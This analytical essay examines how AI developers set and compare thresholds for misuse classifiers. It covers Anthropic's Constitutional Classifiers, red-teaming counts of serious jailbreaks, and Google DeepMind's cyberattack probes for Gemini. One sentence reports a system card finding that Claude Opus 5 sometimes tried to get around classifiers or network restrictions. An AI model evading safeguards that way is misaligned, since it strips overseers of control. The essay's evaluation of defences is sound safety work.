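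A fixed rate also doesn't change with the number or seriousness of attacks. If misuse becomes ten times as common, or a new model could give more dangerous help, a developer may want to accept more false alarms. Luo and colleagues found that two filters can block the same number of prompts but stop very different amounts of harm. Of the harmful requests in jailbreak templates that got past their original filter, 35.4% produced harmful answers. When a filter trained on which attacks succeed blocked the same number of requests, that share fell to 6.2%. Someone who looked only at the FPR, without weighing the harm from these answers, would miss this difference.

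But it is very hard to estimate how much worse a miss is than a false flag. For the invented classifier at the start, on a million exchanges with 100 harmful ones, moving from an FPR of 0.1% to 1% adds 750 false flags for each extra catch, and moving from 1% to 5% adds 8,000. A developer who thinks a miss is somewhere between 500 and 10,000 times as bad as a false flag could justify any of the three rates. If the true prevalence is ten times lower, the same steps add 7,500 and 80,000 false flags per extra catch, so an error in estimating prevalence matters as much as an error in estimating how bad a miss is relative to a false flag.

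Security companies have faced this problem too. *Deep Neural Network Based Malware Detection Using Two Dimensional Binary Program Features* (2015) converts a detector's score into the probability that a file is malware, which requires an assumed ratio of malware to harmless files on each customer's network. With a misuse filter, attackers can also change the ratio of misuse to harmless traffic. If the threshold falls whenever misuse becomes more common, they could send thousands of crude attacks to make the filter block more harmless users.

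Defenders of cost weighting can answer that rough cost estimates are better than none, and that a developer can test a range of them. If the same threshold does well across the range, the uncertainty doesn't matter. Otherwise, the developer learns that the choice of threshold depends on a judgement about harm that more traffic data can't settle.

A developer can choose the target FPR by weighing false positives against missed harmful content, then hold that rate fixed for daily operation and for comparing classifiers. The developer can reconsider the target when a shift in traffic makes the classifier miss much more harmful content at that rate. After such a shift, the developer should compare the TPR at the old threshold and at the reset one before deciding which to use.

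## How developers compare the safeguards they deploy

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published how they set thresholds for classifiers that monitor real users. Anthropic sets a fixed refusal rate on ordinary conversations, while Google DeepMind minimises a weighted combination of false alarms and misses.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained guard models on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One classifier read the user's input and another read the model's output. An early prototype went through an estimated 3,000 hours or more of *red-teaming*, in which people try to break a system to find its weaknesses. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a dangerous field. But the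 prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the red-teaming result is weak evidence about a filter that a company could use.

The team then widened the list of permitted content and reset the thresholds. The improved classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons blocked about 1.74% of traffic. They blocked more of the prompts collected during red-teaming than the prototype had, though the red-teamers had no chance to adapt to the new classifiers.

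The 0.38% figure cited in later comparisons comes from another version, which covered only chemical weapons. The model refused 19 more of 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations with those classifiers than without them, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. Because there were so few extra refusals, the 95% interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.59 points.

To set the thresholds for this version, the team tried many combinations for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts within three limits:

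- a rise of at most 0.5 percentage points in false positives on WildChat conversations with several turns
- a false-positive rate of at most 5% on single WildChat messages
- a rise of at most 5 points on OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts.

With classifiers, the model refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The trained classifiers also stopped more attacks and added fewer refusals than any of the three prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tested as filters, so their advantage doesn't depend on matching the thresholds.

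### Matched on WildChat but not on live traffic

For the January 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues first compared the older design, which had separate input and output classifiers, with a single exchange classifier. Before red-teaming began, they set both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. They later tested two systems that use less compute by checking most traffic only lightly. The last column below adds 95% intervals, calculated as if the jailbreaks were independent events.

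| System | Refusals on production traffic | Serious jailbreaks | Red-teaming queries | Jailbreaks per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10 to 32) |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32) |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 21) |
| Final system | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) |

The first two systems refused the same share of WildChat, but on live traffic the older pair refused 730 queries per million and the exchange classifier refused 380. If the two live rates are comparable, the exchange classifier was at a disadvantage in red-teaming, because its threshold could have been lowered to catch more attacks without refusing more live queries than the older pair did.

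The live rates may not be comparable, though. The team measured them in the first week after each deployment, so the traffic was different each time. Some of the gap between the rates could come from differences in users rather than in the classifiers.

### How much the red-teaming counts can support

A jailbreak counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The exchange classifier had about half as many serious jailbreaks per query as the older pair of classifiers. An exact test shows how likely a gap that large would be by chance alone.

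Suppose the two systems are equally hard to break. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, so each of the 15 jailbreaks had a 24.5% chance of being one against it. The probability that it would have two or fewer is

P = Σ (from k = 0 to 2) C(15, k) × 0.245^k × 0.755^(15 − k) ≈ 0.25

If the two systems were equally hard to break, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about one time in four. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.05 to 2.1, so the exchange classifier could be anywhere from twenty times harder to break to twice as easy. If the observed rates are the true ones, detecting the difference with 80% probability at the one-sided 5% level would take around 1.7 million queries against each system.

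The real uncertainty is larger, because red-teaming queries are not independent. A skilled attacker may send thousands of them while refining one idea, and may then find several jailbreaks in a row. The number of queries counted also depends partly on the classifier. The team counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who used the programme for other purposes. A classifier that refuses more readily could push more users over that limit, which would lower its jailbreak rate per query even if it stopped no more jailbreaks.

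The gap is smaller for the worst jailbreaks, those that got answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers found four against the older pair (5.8 per million queries) and one against the exchange classifier (4.4 per million). They reported that the four took an average of 27 hours each and the one took 100 hours. A single case is not enough to show that such jailbreaks usually take longer to find against the exchange classifier.

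The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older pair of classifiers and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this difference matters much, because Sharma and colleagues had found that a system's robustness depends mostly on its classifiers. In that earlier work, red-teaming prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training, 14% with it, and 0.5% once both classifiers were added.

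But this experiment did not compare two models of different ability. Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse. Two of them cut Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. A more capable model may still give useful answers after a drop like that, so the exchange classifier may have had the harder task.

Pooling all three newer systems gives somewhat better evidence. Together they had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair, and the same exact test gives a probability of about 0.045. This supports the newer designs as a group, but the evidence is weaker than 0.045 suggests if the evaluator decided to pool after seeing the counts.

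The team also changed the programme's rules for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. The extra help and larger reward should make jailbreaks easier to find, but the new questions may have been harder. Experts outside the programme also found universal jailbreaks against the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The programme's counts therefore depend on the testers as well as the system they attacked.

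### What a cascade does to the false-positive rate

The exchange classifier required about 50% more computation than the older pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage *cascade*, in which a classifier that uses little computation checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier instead of refusing them.

The developers set the first-stage threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming. At that threshold, about 10% of traffic went to the second stage. They set the second threshold so that the second classifier alone would flag 0.1% of WildChat, which means the whole cascade can flag at most 0.1%.

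Suppose the first stage flags 98% of harmful exchanges and 10% of harmless ones, and the second stage alone would flag 80% and 0.1%. If the system refuses only exchanges that both stages flag, it catches between 78% and 80% of harmful exchanges, depending on how much the stages' misses overlap, and refuses at most 0.1% of harmless ones. Adding the first stage lowers detection by at most two percentage points and keeps 90% of harmless traffic from reaching the second stage, which takes more compute. A comparison with other safeguards should still match the final refusal rate on harmless exchanges, not the first stage's 10%.

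In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations is the first stage, and its score also counts at the second:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Because the probe affects both stages, the developer has to run the whole system on a control sample to set the final threshold, rather than the second classifier alone. The probe escalated about 5.5% of live traffic and the system refused 0.05% of live traffic, so it refused about 0.9% of escalated exchanges. Measuring the refusal rate only among escalated exchanges would give a figure about 18 times the rate users experience.

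The probe cut the cascade's computation from 28% of the older pair's in the first version to 3.5% in the final system. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe did better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as well as the larger one. Averaging its logits with the larger classifier's did better still. The team chose the best weights on the test set, which inflates the combination's measured performance, but equal weights worked almost as well.

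However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even when all of them had the same false-positive rate on WildChat. Chemists and biologists make up a small share of WildChat's users, but they are the most likely to trigger a weapons filter.

### Shadow deployment

The 0.05% came from a *shadow deployment*, in which a classifier scores live traffic without acting on the result. Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. A shadow deployment lets a developer check a threshold on current traffic before a mistake can affect users, but it doesn't show how users react to a refusal. Some would reword the question and try again, which would change the traffic and perhaps the flag rate.

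The paper defines 0.05% as the share of all queries that the system would refuse, which is a flag rate. Anthropic's public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries, which would be an FPR. The public wording therefore probably overstates the false alarms slightly.

The summary also describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the 0.38% was the increase in refusals caused by a classifier for chemical weapons alone, on a sample from about a year earlier. The older pair that the team rebuilt for the new paper covered all four kinds of weapon and refused 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the drop about 32%. The final system refused more than the exchange classifier or the first cascade, so it is an improvement mainly in compute use, and perhaps in robustness.

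A developer could make a much better comparison by using shadow deployment to run the old and new classifiers on the same traffic at the same time. The developer would set both to flag the same share of traffic, then have reviewers read only the exchanges that only one classifier flagged. Exchanges that both flagged add equally to each classifier's false alarms and correct flags, so they can't affect which one is better.

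### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that now run in Gemini products. They chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted error:

weighted error = Σ (w_i × error_i) / Σ w_i

Each error is either the miss rate on one set of attacks or the false-positive rate on one set of harmless prompts. The team gave false positives on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false positives on harmless security questions a weight of 2. It reasoned that real attacks are very rare, that flagging ordinary users should almost never happen, and that occasionally flagging a security question is acceptable.

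The data for choosing thresholds contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks. The false-alarm rate counted ten times as much as the miss rate, so lowering the threshold was worthwhile only if each extra percentage point of false alarms brought at least ten extra points of detection. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, weighting the rates this way implies that a single miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a single false alarm.

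This rule gives different classifiers different false-positive rates. If harmless and harmful scores are normally distributed with equal spread and their means are 2.5 standard deviations apart, the best threshold gives an FPR of 1.5% and a TPR of 63%. If the means are 3.5 standard deviations apart, it gives an FPR of 0.8% and a TPR of 86%. The better classifier has both a lower FPR and a higher TPR, so its TPR advantage would be larger if the two were compared at the same FPR.

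The choice of weights can also change the ranking. The team first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because miss rates were extremely high. With the final weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted judge had the lowest weighted error, at 2.04%. With the earlier weights it came eighth, behind six probes and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge had no threshold to adjust, so its verdicts were identical both times, while the team could set stricter thresholds for the probes when misses counted for less.

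### From short inputs to very long ones

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, but training probes on inputs that long costs 22 times as much as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore trained most probes only on short prompts, then tested them on long ones at the same thresholds. They made the long prompts, most of which exceeded 900,000 tokens, by adding whole code repositories to ordinary coding questions and to attack requests.

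| Classifier | FPR, short | FPR, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
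| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

The probes perform similarly on short prompts but fail in opposite ways on long ones. The first probe averages scores across the prompt, so a single harmful request among a million tokens barely raises the result. It therefore raises few false alarms but misses almost every attack. A probe that takes the highest score anywhere in the prompt is more likely to flag a long prompt, even a harmless one, because it has far more tokens that could score high. MultiMax, which adds up the highest token scores from several such detectors, caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

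The selected probe is a variant of an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token in an average. It computes these weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. This compromise kept false positives and false negatives fairly low without training on long prompts.

Some of these failures might be due only to misplaced thresholds. A developer can see how long a prompt is, so they could easily set a separate threshold for long ones. This could help the probe that uses the highest moving average, which may be able to trade some of its 98% detection rate for fewer false alarms. Each published error rate is for a single threshold, so these rates don't show what the detection rate would be at an FPR of 1%.

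Small differences between the best rows mean little. The test had 812 harmless long prompts, so the selected probe's 1.23% false-positive rate is 10 false alarms and the judge's 0.7% is 6. The 95% interval for the probe's rate runs from about 0.6% to 2.3%. The team trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. When it simulated repeating that process, the top designs were about equally likely to perform best.

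Kramár and colleagues built a cascade too, but it works differently from Anthropic's. The probe clears an input with a low score, flags one with a high score by itself, and asks a Gemini model only about scores in between. The false-positive rate of the whole system is therefore

FPR = share of harmless inputs above the upper threshold + share that fall in between and that Gemini flags

The probe can cause a false alarm on an input that Gemini never checks, so matching Gemini's own FPR would not control the cascade's total FPR. The two thresholds let the developer adjust that total, which was impossible with the Gemini judge alone. When about 8% of inputs went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars overlap.

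### What developers disclose

Developers publish figures that measure different things on different inputs.

| Developer | What it has published | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thresholds set to refuse 0.1% | WildChat |
| Anthropic | 0.05% of queries flagged, 5.5% escalated | A month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |
| Google DeepMind | FPR and miss rates for each kind of input | Test sets, some based on anonymised user traffic |
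| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding needless refusals | Difficult requests from production and human red-teaming |

The claim in the last row comes from OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model. The claim is about how the model responds, not how often a separate classifier flags messages, and it gives the direction of the change but not its size.

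A small percentage in a system card may also measure something other than false alarms. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions the model itself tried to get around classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately.

One set of figures compares companies on the same inputs. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that safety classifiers triggered on 42% of a benchmark called FrontierBench for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5% for Opus 5, while OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered. If the benchmark's tasks are all legitimate, these are false-positive rates, but they don't show which classifier is best, because a classifier that catches nothing also scores 0%. Zhang, Guan and colleagues found two guards that blocked none of 100 harmful prompts, 100 hard benign prompts and 100 ordinary ones when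 the prompts reached them through a channel other than text.

The fall from 42% to 5% might not come from a better classifier either. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Anthropic's cyber safeguards for Opus 5 now let users look for vulnerabilities in source code, though not in compiled programs, so some requests that once counted as violations are permitted. Vetted security professionals can also have blocks lifted. This removes some of the hardest benign traffic from the filter, so the flag rate would fall even if the classifier and its threshold stayed the same.

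Outsiders can measure some false-positive rates themselves. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a test that sends harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an academic benchmark, to Fable 5 and uses Claude Opus 4.8 as a control. The control helps separate the new classifier's blocks from refusals that would have happened anyway. But exam questions are unlike most traffic. According to the write-up, Anthropic can also retune the classifier on its servers without changing the model, so two tests a month apart could give different rates for what appears to be the same product.

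To compare developers properly, an outsider would need:

- results on the same harmless inputs, with ordinary and hard ones reported separately
- detection rates on the same attacks, under one definition of what counts as harmful
- either the scores or the results at several thresholds, so that the false-positive rates can be matched
- the unit behind each rate, such as a message or a whole conversation, and whether a flag means a refusal, a switch to a weaker model or a second check
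- the number of inputs, the dates and the classifier version
- which users are exempt.

Developers could provide most of the information needed to compare their safeguards without releasing their classifiers or private logs. An independent tester could keep a secret set of harmless conversations and attacks, and each company could run its full system on them at several thresholds and report only how many of each it flagged. At the 0.1% false-positive rate that Anthropic uses, the set would need about 100,000 harmless conversations.
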